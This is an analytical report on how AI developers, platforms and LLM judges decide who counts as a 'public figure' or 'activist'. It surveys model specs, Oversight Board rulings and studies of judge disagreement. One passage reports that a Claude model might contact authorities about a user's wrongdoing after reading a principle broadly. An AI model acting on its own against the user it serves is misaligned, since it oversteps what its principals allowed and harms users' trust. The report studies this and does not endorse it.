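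OpenAI organized the new version around five values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. The person discussed is among those affected, whatever her standing. OpenAI also kept its default of approaching questions objectively. A user can ask for a one-sided view, but the model shouldn't assume he wants one. If it follows this rule, people who dislike the flood campaigner should get the same description of her as her supporters do, unless they ask for something else.

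The privacy guidance now includes "contextual integrity", the idea that information suited to one setting may be out of place in another. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. If she later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, the draft shouldn't reveal the pregnancy. The example concerns the user's own privacy, but the idea would also suit information about people whom users discuss. The campaigner's street name, for example, is unremarkable in a letter to her but dangerous in a post calling for people to confront her.

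In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He noticed that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of "private personal information" when explaining the purpose of its fixed rules. He also criticized many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older example of the mayor's phone number has the same weakness. A harder example, such as a local activist whose past is of some public interest, would clarify the meaning of "public figure" more than another easy one. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the Spec shouldn't be read as a description of what they do.

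### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people it talks to and also "the people its actions affect", which covers both a head of state and a flood campaigner. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few extreme actions, such as helping with weapons capable of mass casualties. For most other requests, it asks Claude to weigh factors such as how likely and severe the harm would be, whether the people concerned consented, and how vulnerable they are. Someone's fame can matter in that weighing, but the constitution sets no threshold for it.

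Anthropic has used the category "public figure" more directly in the system prompts for its own apps. In the prompt it published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Claude "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures" when a user asks for creative writing. Claude also avoids persuasive writing that attributes invented quotations to them. Anthropic didn't define "public figure" in the prompt.

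This rule protects public people more than private ones, the reverse of the usual status rule. Taken literally, it discourages a limerick about a head of state but doesn't cover one about the user's neighbour. Anthropic surely didn't mean to make neighbours easier targets, and Claude's other training may well protect them. A rule meant to prevent false quotations attributed to politicians can still discourage ordinary satire. Calling the campaigner a public figure would protect her under Anthropic's prompt but expose her under a rule that permits satire of public people.

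Google's general policy for its AI products prohibits impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" in order to deceive, whether or not the individual is famous. Google's developer documentation for its Imagen image generator, however, listed "celebrity" as a filter category without a test for who counts as one. The policy would forbid a user from impersonating the flood campaigner to deceive people, but the filter might not recognize her.

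xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has prohibited pornographic depictions of "persons" of any standing. In January 2026, after Grok users had altered photographs of women to undress them, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of "real people" into revealing clothing. A status category would have been a poor tool for this problem. The harm was much the same whether the woman was a singer or a student, and a filter that protected only celebrities would have left the student exposed.

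### Four designs applied to the same campaigner

These rules use several designs, and the flood campaigner's case shows how they differ. As before, she has 120,000 followers, three article titles and no office. Suppose a developer wants to allow pictures that mock public people while protecting private people. One user asks for a realistic photograph of the campaigner taking cash from a rival housebuilder, which never happened. Another asks for a cartoon of her as a duck directing traffic in a flooded street. The table applies an invented, simplified version of each design.

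| Design | Fake bribery photo | Duck cartoon | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined category: users may mock "public figures" | Unclear | Unclear | Asking another model, or the same one again |
| Threshold: a public figure has a million followers or five article titles | Refuse | Refuse | Two more article titles |
| Opt-out list: users may depict anyone who hasn't objected | Allow | Allow | A form from the campaigner |
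| Harm rule: no realistic pictures of real people doing damaging things they didn't do | Refuse | Allow | How realistic the picture looks |

The harm rule handles the two requests most sensibly because it is the only design that distinguishes between the two pictures. The others depend on who the campaigner is, so they treat both requests alike. The threshold blocks a harmless cartoon today, and it would allow a forged photograph of a crime once two more newspapers had covered the campaigner. A developer could add a separate ban on forgeries to any of these designs, but that ban would itself be a harm rule, and most of the design's usefulness would come from it.

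A harm rule also works when the model is wrong about who is famous. A model with outdated training data may treat the campaigner as unknown, or confuse her with a politician of the same name. It should still refuse the bribery photo, because the rule applies to both women. If the rule depended on an undefined category, the same mistake could reverse the answer.

The harm rule also relies on vague words, "realistic" and "damaging". To judge damage, a model still has to consider the person's public standing, as one fact among several. A head of state can deny a fake photograph on national television within the hour, while the campaigner might lose a council vote before the regional paper prints a correction. But a fake video of the head of state declaring war could do far more damage than any picture of the campaigner. A model that weighs harm in every request may also produce the unpredictable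 results that the Supreme Court wanted to avoid in *Gertz*.

Harm is a weaker guide to what a model should write when the ridicule involves no forgery. A limerick about a prime minister's vanity may hurt him as much as one about a plumber's vanity hurts the plumber, but people should be free to write about the prime minister because he governs them. A developer who wants to protect private people from mockery therefore still needs some way to decide who is public. A threshold that the model can override might provide one.

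An opt-out is most useful when the person depicted knows something that the model can't learn from a fame test or a harm rule, such as that the campaigner has a stalker who collects pictures of her. Developers could let people like her object to any realistic picture of themselves without proving they are famous, but not let senior officials block cartoons about how they govern. This would bring back one judgment about status, but it is much easier to tell whether someone is a senior official than whether a flood campaigner is a public figure.

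## How human decision-makers have sorted borderline people

When a developer leaves "public figure" undefined, the model must make a judgment that human reviewers already make every day. Some reviewers have published their reasons, and others have left enough records to tally their decisions. Meta's Oversight Board has published the most detailed reasons, and its members sometimes disagree publicly about how to classify the same person.

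### A teenage athlete and the word "voluntary"

In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), the Oversight Board ruled on two posts from the United States. One showed a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom. The other showed a transgender girl winning a state championship race, with a caption that named her, called her a "boy who thinks he's a girl" and used male pronouns. The second post had about 140,000 views. One user reported it, and Meta left it up.

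Meta's bullying policy has a rule against "claims about gender identity", which Meta interprets as a ban on misgendering a particular person. That person's age and status determine whether the rule protects them.

| Person targeted | Does the rule protect them? |
|---|---|
| Private adult | Only if they report the post themselves |
| Adult public figure | No |
| Private minor aged 13 or over | Yes, without having to report it |
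| Minor who is an involuntary public figure | Yes, without having to report it |
| Minor who is a voluntary public figure | No |

Every member agreed that the bathroom video didn't violate the bullying policy under this rule, because the woman was a private adult and hadn't reported the post.

Meta first decided that the athlete was a public figure, because athletes "automatically become public figures" once they appear in a specified number of news articles, whether the coverage is good or bad. So although Meta's public wording is "substantial news coverage", its reviewers still use a specific number, which the ruling doesn't give. Meta then decided that she was a voluntary public figure because she had "engaged with" her fame. Its evidence was that, the year before the race, she had talked to a school newspaper about her transition.

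The Board rejected that evidence as too thin to show that a child had chosen to be a public figure. Its members split over whether other evidence did. The majority pointed to her decision to enter a state championship, which draws large crowds and reporters. She had already been in the news for earlier competitions, so she knew what to expect. The majority also thought that treating older children as voluntary public figures respects their ability to make choices about their public lives.

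The minority replied that choosing to race isn't the same as choosing to be famous. Reporters were interested in the girl because of her gender identity, which she doesn't control, and there was no sign that she had sought their attention or made use of it. These members would have treated her as an involuntary public figure at most. They also objected to letting an arbitrary number of online articles reduce a child's protection.

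Both sides knew the same facts about her but disagreed about whether the activity or the fame has to be voluntary, which *Gertz* also left unclear. If only the activity has to be voluntary, nearly every well-known athlete qualifies, and the involuntary category is limited to people such as crime victims. If the fame itself has to be voluntary, a champion swimmer who refuses all interviews could still count as involuntary, even with millions watching. The majority's reading is easier to apply because a reviewer can check whether someone entered a race, but not whether she wanted the fame that followed. It also means that this girl could have kept her protection only by giving up high-level competition.

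Meta told the Board that the post would have broken the rule on gender identity if the athlete hadn't been a voluntary public figure. That label therefore determined whether the post broke the rule, but it may not have affected whether the post stayed online, because Meta said it would have kept both videos up anyway under its exception for newsworthy content. The Board's minority had other reasons for removing the post, including the risk of discrimination and violence against transgender people.

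### An activist in a photograph

Meta found it easier to classify the woman in the Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2023). In May 2021, a Facebook user in Iraq posted a photograph of her with a bruised face and body. The caption joked that she had written to her husband asking for a veil, misspelled the word as "donkey" (the two look alike in Arabic), and deserved the beating that followed. She was in fact a Syrian activist whom the Assad government had imprisoned, and the people who beat her were believed to be linked to that government.

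Meta's regional team recognized her, and the company classed her as a limited scope public figure because she was known mainly for her activism. Meta's *Image of Gender Based Violence* (2023) explains that the rule against mocking someone's injuries then covered both private individuals and limited scope public figures. So a reviewer who took her for an unknown private woman would have reached the same result. The label would have mattered only if Meta had thought she was famous for something else, such as acting. In June 2023 Meta moved the rule into its protections for everyone, although the current text gives full public figures weaker protection than others.

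Her main problem was that nobody at Meta looked at the post. It had been up for nearly two years when a user reported it three times in February 2023. Meta's system closed those reports automatically when no reviewer reached them within 48 hours, and the company removed the post only after the Board chose the case. The caption didn't name her, so even a reviewer who opened a report might not have known who she was. The bullying policy wouldn't have applied if nobody could identify her.

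### Press coverage and the speed of removal

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes very different treatment of two women who were both labeled public figures. An Instagram account posted an AI-generated nude resembling an Indian public figure. A member of a Facebook group for AI art posted an AI-generated nude of an American public figure being groped. Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" covered everyone, so the women's status shouldn't have affected the result.

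Meta's software removed the American image automatically because it matched a picture in a bank of forbidden images. Meta's specialists had added that picture after reviewing an earlier post by someone else. The Indian image wasn't in the bank. A user reported it as pornography, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed the report. The same thing happened to the user's appeal. Meta took the image down after the Board selected the case, and added it to the bank only after the Board asked why it hadn't.

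Meta said it banked the American image because media reports showed that it was spreading, and didn't bank the Indian one because it had no such reports. It doesn't bank every forbidden image, since a mistake in the bank can cause many wrongful removals. News coverage therefore helped the American woman, whereas under much of Meta's bullying policy it would reduce a person's protection by making her a public figure. Two images can't show that Meta is generally slower to help Indian women, and these two differed in other ways. The American image also broke a rule on sexual activity, and an earlier copy had happened to reach the specialists.

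A private woman is even less likely to get this kind of help. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, decided in June 2026, concerned an Instagram video of a woman adjusting her dress with her underwear visible. A friend of the woman reported it and told the Board that it was an AI-generated impersonation. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she hadn't reported the video herself. The friend said the woman had already closed her account.

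Meta removes intimate images of this kind only if it has a sign that the person didn't consent. The sign can be a report from her, a vengeful caption, or confirmation from an independent source such as the police or the press. Meta says it applies these signs equally to public and non-public figures. But newspapers seldom cover a fake video of someone unknown, so famous women have an extra way to get an image removed.

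The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and asked it to treat AI-generated sexual impersonation as a sign of non-consent in itself. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (September 2026), Meta rejected that signal as not "operationally feasible", arguing that it could lead it to remove images people had shared willingly. Meta was still considering whether to let trusted friends report on a victim's behalf.

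Personal contacts can also get a reviewer's attention. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, another June 2026 decision, concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice shown a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta banned the account for threats it would forbid against anyone, so the journalist's status didn't decide the case. But Meta's staff reviewed the posts together only after she complained to employees she knew. The flood campaigner probably knows nobody at Meta and would have to use the ordinary reporting form.

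### Twitter's ban on private people's pictures

On November 30, 2021, Twitter banned users from posting pictures of private individuals without their consent. The company was concerned that misuse of such pictures could especially harm women, activists, dissidents and members of minority communities, according to a statement quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Change in Twitter's Private Information Policy*. The public-interest exception, quoted in BetaNews' *Twitter updates privacy policy to ban unauthorized images and videos of people* (2021), covered "public figures or individuals", so reviewers had to judge who was in a picture and why someone had posted it.

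Suppose a journalist photographs a man marching at a far-right rally. He holds no office and has few followers, so he looks like a private individual. But he is taking part in a public political event, and readers may have good reason to know who was there. A reviewer would remove the picture if they considered only his status, but would probably keep it if they took the event into account.

Within days, far-right activists began using Twitter's private image policy to report accounts that identified extremists. Twitter admitted that its teams had made "several errors" under the volume of "coordinated and malicious reports", according to The Hill's *Twitter says it mistakenly suspended accounts after 'coordinated and malicious reports'*. The company had wrongly suspended 12 journalists and anti-extremism researchers, according to Engadget's *Twitter mistakenly suspended users after extremists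 abused its private image policy*. Twitter began reversing the suspensions and opened an internal review.

Those 12 suspensions don't give an error rate, because Twitter didn't say how many reports it received or how many it handled correctly. It is also unclear how many of the mistakes the vague rule caused. Reviewers may have misjudged who was private, or they may have been working too fast to consider the exception.

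### Google's delisting decisions

Google's reviewers have classified far more people than the Oversight Board has. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove pages from the results for their own names if their privacy outweighs the public's interest. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, by Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues at Google (2019), analysed the first five years of requests, in which 502,648 requesters asked Google to remove 3,231,694 web addresses. The requester is usually the person discussed, and the users are the people who search for that name.

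At least one human reviewer considers every request. Reviewers look at whether the request is valid, who the requester is, what the page contains and who published it. Since January 2016 they have also given each requester a label. One label, public figure outside government, covers people known internationally or with a "significant role in public life" in a region or area, such as an academic famous in their field. The flood campaigner might qualify because of her standing in her region.

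| Requester | Addresses requested | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 104,976 | 77.2% |
| Private individual | 1,582,249 | 46.5% |
| Public figure outside government | 74,602 | 37.7% |
| Someone acting for a dead person | 8,008 | 24.3% |
| Current or former official or politician | 65,933 | 13.2% |
| Company | 40,575 | 0% |

Public figures outside government succeeded 8.8 percentage points less often than private individuals, and officials and politicians succeeded 33.3 points less often. The larger gap for officials and politicians is what one would expect if reviewers care more about power than about fame.

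Politicians may also ask Google to remove different kinds of pages than private individuals do. Reviewers delisted 96.8% of pages with personal information, such as a home address, but only 3.4% of pages about someone's political activities. If reviewers ignored status and delisted 97% of personal pages and 3% of political ones, politicians who sent in 90 political pages and 10 personal ones would get about 12% delisted. Private individuals who sent in 50 of each would get 50% delisted. The gap would be larger than the real one, even with status ignored.

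Bertram and colleagues give rates by type of requester and by type of page, but not for the two combined, so readers can't tell how much of the gap this explains. Status certainly played some part, because reviewers were supposed to consider it. In one case, a prominent former politician asked Google to delist a Wikipedia page about a conviction, saying the conviction no longer counted under the law. Google refused, partly because of the politician's public role.

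Legal help could affect the rates too. Since 2016 Google has rejected about a quarter of requests because of mistakes by the requester, such as incomplete addresses. The thousand most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation managers, made 16.3% of requests but obtained 23.4% of the delistings. If celebrities hire such firms more often than other people do, the 8.8-point gap understates how much less protection reviewers give famous people.

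These rates also don't measure how consistently reviewers labeled people. The same reviewers decided the requests and chose the labels, so a reviewer inclined to refuse a request may have been more likely to call the requester a public figure. Bertram and colleagues don't report how often two reviewers gave the same person the same label.

### Wikipedia's notability test

Wikipedia's volunteer editors use a status category, "notable", to decide who gets a biography. A person qualifies if they have received significant coverage in reliable, independent sources. An editor who doubts that someone qualifies can nominate the page for deletion, and other editors then discuss whether to keep it, delete it or merge it into another article. One editor might accept the flood campaigner's clippings as significant coverage, while another might dismiss them as local news.

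*Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) examines how this test affects women. Tripodi observed 15 events where volunteers wrote biographies of women, interviewed 33 people, and collected the records of 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Women were the subjects of 17 to 18% of all biographies on English Wikipedia but consistently more than 25% of those nominated. Editors therefore nominated biographies of women at roughly one and a half times the rate of biographies of men.

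Editors kept about 25% of the women's pages nominated for deletion and 17% of the men's. Tripodi treats a kept page as a mistaken nomination, since one editor thought the person wasn't notable and the discussion ended the other way. In an earlier case, an editor flagged physicist Donna Strickland's biography for deletion within six minutes of its creation in 2014. She still had no page when she won the Nobel Prize four years later.

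The higher keep rate could mean that the system works, because the discussions rescued more of the women. Tripodi considers this reading but replies that each rescue takes up volunteers' time, often in discussions they find hostile. The rescues also don't cancel out the extra nominations. If women are a quarter of the people nominated, these keep rates imply that they are about 23% of those whose pages editors didn't keep, still above their share of all biographies. However, Tripodi cites an earlier study of about 6,300 discussions, in which Adams and colleagues found that women academics were no more likely than men to have their pages deleted.

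Part of the nomination gap may arise because pages about women tend to be newer. Volunteers have recently added many of them, and editors probably check new pages more closely than old ones. Comparing nominations with all existing biographies therefore sets many new pages about women against pages about men that editors accepted years ago. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) partly addresses this problem by analysing how long pages last before editors nominate or delete them. It found that editors nominated women's biographies sooner than men's but took longer to agree to delete them, even after allowing for the size of the discussion. The age of the pages is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

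The difference in keep rates may also reflect organized efforts to save women's biographies. Women in Red, a group that adds biographies of women, uses a bot that alerts members when someone nominates one of its pages for deletion, so they can improve the article before the discussion ends. If men's biographies have fewer organized defenders, editors may keep a smaller share of them even when the nominations were equally mistaken.

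Sources about women may also be harder to find. One editor told Tripodi that she had to search newspaper archives to save her biography of a woman who pioneered radio. An editor who made only a quick web search could nominate such a page for deletion in good faith, and others could then keep it once someone had found the clippings. This would produce both of Tripodi's gaps even if every editor treated men and women alike, because the bias would lie in what newspapers covered and what is online. But it doesn't explain every case. The first version of the page on Lois K. Alexander Lane, who founded two fashion museums, already linked to seven credible sources, including the *Washington Post* and the Smithsonian, but an editor still decided that she hadn't been shown to be notable.

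In *"Too Soon" to Count?*, a follow-up study of academics, Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023) concluded that editors apply the guidelines unequally by race as well as gender. In a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper, *How gender and race cloud notability considerations on Wikipedia*, XOR'easter (2023) questioned whether the study had shown this. The researchers looked only at academics whose pages editors had already nominated, so it is hard to say how editors treat the rest. A more direct test would be to show editors two biographies with the same sources but different names. Doing this on Wikipedia would require publishing pages about invented people, but a language model can be tested this way with just two prompts.

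## Experiments on whether models agree about vague rules

A model can also do the reviewer's job, in which case researchers call it a judge. They show several models the same rule and case and ask each whether the case complies. Developers also use judges in training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model compares two draft answers against a written principle, and its choices help train the final model. If judges read the principle differently, the choice of judge affects what the final model learns.

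### Fifty-six rules and five judges

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, a list of short principles that the company has since replaced. Each rule is a principle reworded as a command beginning "Your response must".

The cases came from WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The judges were five open models: two from Alibaba's Qwen family, two from Google's Gemma family, and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each judge read one rule, one user's message and the reply, then answered yes or no to whether the reply followed the rule. The judges applied every rule to 1,000 conversations, and applied the five rules they disagreed on most to 5,000.

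He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, a quantity from information theory that is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers split evenly. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes, the entropy in bits is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Five judges can split in only three ways, ignoring which side wins.

| Split | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
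| 5–0 | All five agree | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.46 | 0.72 bits |
| 3–2 | −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.44 + 0.53 | 0.97 bits |

A single dissenter already brings the entropy to 0.72, so it rises much more between the first two rows than between the last two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a strict standard, because even five fairly reliable judges, each making independent mistakes 13% of the time, would fail to reach it in about half of all cases.

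Occasional mistakes can't explain how often the judges disagreed about the two worst rules. They disagreed in 86% of conversations about whether a reply would "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". They disagreed in 94% about whether it would "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The average entropy for the equality rule was 0.81, so the judges must have split 3–2 in about half of all conversations.

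I suspect that much of this disagreement is about whether the rule applies at all.

If a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one, the response neither recognizes nor denies anyone's right to equality. A judge that can answer only yes or no must still mark the response as complying or failing, so two judges can give different answers even if they agree on what equality means.

### Broad and narrow readings

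He and colleagues also gave the judges 12 instructions for reading a rule, adapted from the principles American courts use to interpret statutes. Under "Narrow", a judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Under "Broad", it serves the purpose the rule's designer had in mind. The other ten are more specific, such as "Negative Implication", which has the judge treat any list in a rule as complete.

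Suppose a rule forbids ridicule of "activists and journalists", and a user wants a joke about a nurse who has complained publicly about staffing on her ward. In ordinary speech she is neither an activist nor a journalist, so a narrow reading allows the joke. A broad reading might protect her because she is exposed to the same kind of abuse. Negative Implication excludes her because the rule lists only those two groups.

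To find each judge's default reading, the researchers took the conversations where the Narrow and Broad instructions led it to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict matched the one it gave without instructions. All five judges leaned towards broad readings overall, but most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. Broad readings dominated for a rule on minimizing existential risks.

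A broad reading of a rule can lead a model to do things the rule's author never mentioned. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a summary of the research, Nadeem, He and colleagues discuss Anthropic's report that a Claude model might contact the authorities about a user's serious wrongdoing. They suggest that the model could have interpreted a principle about choosing responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run" as supporting this.

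On the five most disputed rules, most instructions reduced disagreement, though none came close to removing it. Average entropy on the equality rule fell from 0.81 to 0.55 under Negative Implication, but only to 0.79 under Narrow. On the rule about preferring human control, Negative Implication cut entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, while Broad raised it to 0.66. On the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 instructions added more disagreement to cases where the judges had agreed than they removed from the others.

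The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued, in a passage quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), that principles of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because they use general terms that also need interpreting. For example, telling judges to read "activist" in its ordinary sense helps only if they agree on what that sense is.

### Rewriting the rules

A developer can instead change the rule. He and colleagues gave one Qwen judge model each of the 12 instructions in turn and treated the results as the verdicts of 12 interpreters. They then had a smaller Qwen model rewrite the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most, to reduce the disagreement.

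The researchers tried two methods. In the first, the smaller model proposed ten revisions per round, and they kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the second, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing disagreement and for staying close to the original wording. Seven people then checked whether the new rules meant the same thing as the originals.

The table shows the best revisions that also passed this check, with average entropy over 5,000 new conversations.

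| Subject of the rule | Change in wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" became "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | "respect" became "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" became "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
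| Long-term risks | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

In the first three rows, the rewriter turned a duty into a prohibition. This solves the pancake problem, because a recipe doesn't oppose torture but clearly doesn't promote it. The new wording doesn't make "cruelty" or "privacy" more precise, so the interpreters could still disagree about a borderline insult or a partly public address. The torture rule also became weaker, since a reply can now comply without opposing torture. Even so, a majority of the seven people thought the revision mostly preserved the meaning.

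The first method often changed the meaning much more. It turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but a developer concerned about long-term risks probably didn't want one.

These results also come from one judge reading a rule in 12 ways, so they don't show that different models would agree on the new wording. One model can be consistent about a rule that models disagree about. For example, the five judges disagreed more about the equality rule than about any other, yet it was among the most stable rules when the single Qwen judge read it in different ways.

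A similar rewrite could help with a status rule. "Protect activists" doesn't specify how a model should treat people it can't classify, so a developer could replace it with a rule that has a default, such as "treat a person as private unless they clearly hold public office." Judges would probably agree more often under the new rule, but the developer would have gained that consistency by changing who gets protection. Film stars, for example, would count as private.

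### One rule among many

He and colleagues tested one rule at a time, but a deployed model may have to follow dozens. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a simplified set of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges assessed 500 conversations against each rule alone and against the whole set, five times each.

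The judges were more lenient when given all 57 rules at once than when given a single rule. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI's reply suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always towards leniency.

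Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict on the whole set of rules with the verdict implied by its separate answers. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Chance alone would produce some of this growth. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, 57 separate questions will produce at least one false report in 68% of conversations. The comparison of individual rules is better evidence of leniency because errors don't accumulate across rules.

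A rule protecting activists might therefore work well when tested alone but less well inside a full specification. Training one judge to reconcile its verdicts reduced the share of conversations in which they conflicted from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped, and the two best rewrites added explicit priorities and exemptions.

### Stress-testing a specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for weak points in written rules by creating requests on which models were likely to disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the values in each pair, as well as versions in which the user already favoured one of the values. After removing failed attempts,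 the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

In one scenario, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. A model can't fully follow this instruction and also give the board sound advice.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour). The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the 12 scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. The researchers counted a disagreement score of 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six answers scored 2 and six scored 5, the disagreement score would be 1.5.

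In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. The researchers wrote these requests to divide the models, so the result doesn't mean that models disagree on a quarter of everyday questions.

To link disagreement to gaps in the rules, Zhang and colleagues checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged the answers by majority vote. o3 was also one of the five OpenAI models, so it judged its own answers too. All five answers failed the check for 0.7% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed little, and for 9.7% of requests where they disagreed most.

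The researchers reasoned that five very different answers should include at least one that a clear rule allows, so if all five fail, the rules may contradict each other. This is a sensible way to find passages that need rewriting, but it can't prove a passage is faulty, since all five models could handle a difficult request badly. The researchers also counted an answer as failing if the judges called its compliance "ambiguous", so unclear rules raise the failure rate partly by definition.

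The judges often disagreed. Two judges gave the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time, depending on the pair, and about 72% on average. Judges who flagged answers at random, at the same overall rate, would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, meaning that actual agreement covered 20 of the 48 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement.

Some of these disagreements were about how to apply words that seem clear. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because everything in it was true. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Both judges had the full curriculum, much as the Oversight Board's members all had the same facts about the teenage athlete.

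### From vague rules to real people

No published study appears to have measured how consistently models apply the words "public figure", "influential", "activist" or "notable" to real people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) comes closest. It measured how well 36 models recognize 4,685 named people and things, including olympiad medallists, chefs and podcasts. Recognition matters for rules that depend on a person's status, but two models can recognize the same campaigner and still disagree about whether she is an activist.

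The general experiments give good reason to expect disagreement about borderline people, but their percentages don't apply to labels like "activist". Judges could all agree about heads of state and plumbers, so a sample full of such people would produce a low average entropy even if the judges disagreed widely about the flood campaigner. The pancake problem is also less serious for a label, since it makes sense to ask whether a pancake chef is an activist, so agreement could be higher than it was on Anthropic's rules.

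Differences in knowledge could lower agreement between models. In the experiments by He and colleagues, every judge had the whole conversation. A model given only a person's name has to rely on what it learned in training, and two models may recall different facts about her. Even if they agree on her status, they may disagree about what the rule allows. A study of status rules has to measure these steps separately.

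### A test for "activist"

Asking models how vague they find the word would probably give misleading results, though it would cost less than testing the word on people. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of measuring vagueness using 20 university speech policies. Models' direct ratings of the policies only weakly matched how much people disagreed when applying the policies to real campus controversies. Simulated people who judged each case did better, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but that is still too low for them to replace human judges.

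One way to test whether models agree on who counts as an "activist" uses 192 real adults from the United States, Brazil, India and Nigeria. They are divided by country, gender and association with left-leaning or right-leaning politics in their own country, into 16 groups of 12. In each group, two people are clearly activists, two clearly aren't, and eight are borderline, such as a lawyer who brings test cases or a singer who campaigns between tours. A politically balanced human panel sorts people into these three categories beforehand.

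Each person gets a 150-word biography based on published facts, without the word "activist" or close synonyms. The judges are six models, each from a different company, because models from one company may share training data and mistakes. They answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and "unclear" counts as half a yes. The prompts contain nothing about the user, so that the answers depend only on the person discussed.

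The question has four wordings, which must all have the same meaning. One asks whether it would be wrong to call the person an activist, so its answers are reversed for scoring. "Is she known mainly for activism?" is closer to Meta's rule, but it belongs in a separate test because a singer could be an activist without being known mainly for activism.

Each judge answers each wording five times, for 23,040 answers in all. The repeats are needed because a single model's answers also vary. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, asked models which of two answers a written principle favoured. Different models agreed 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with itself only 81% of the time. Without that baseline, a researcher could attribute disagreement to differences between models when it would appear with just one.

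Dong and colleagues use a disagreement score that can separate these two sources, which entropy alone can't do. If *m* is the overall share of yes answers, the score is 4*m*(1 − *m*), which runs from 0 to 1. It is exactly the sum of disagreement within judges and disagreement between them. The table applies the score to invented results for four people.

| Person | Share of yes answers from the six judges | Entropy | Within judges | Between judges |
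|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder of a campaign against landmines | 100% from all six | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flood campaigner | 50% from all six | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Farmer who blocks roads over fuel tax | 100% from three, 0% from three | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lawyer who brings test cases | 90% from three, 30% from three | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The campaigner and the farmer have the same entropy, but the same model may change its answer about the campaigner when asked again, while answers about the farmer change only when the user switches to another company's model. A clearer definition might help with both. A developer could also make its model's treatment of the campaigner more stable by recording the first decision and reusing it.

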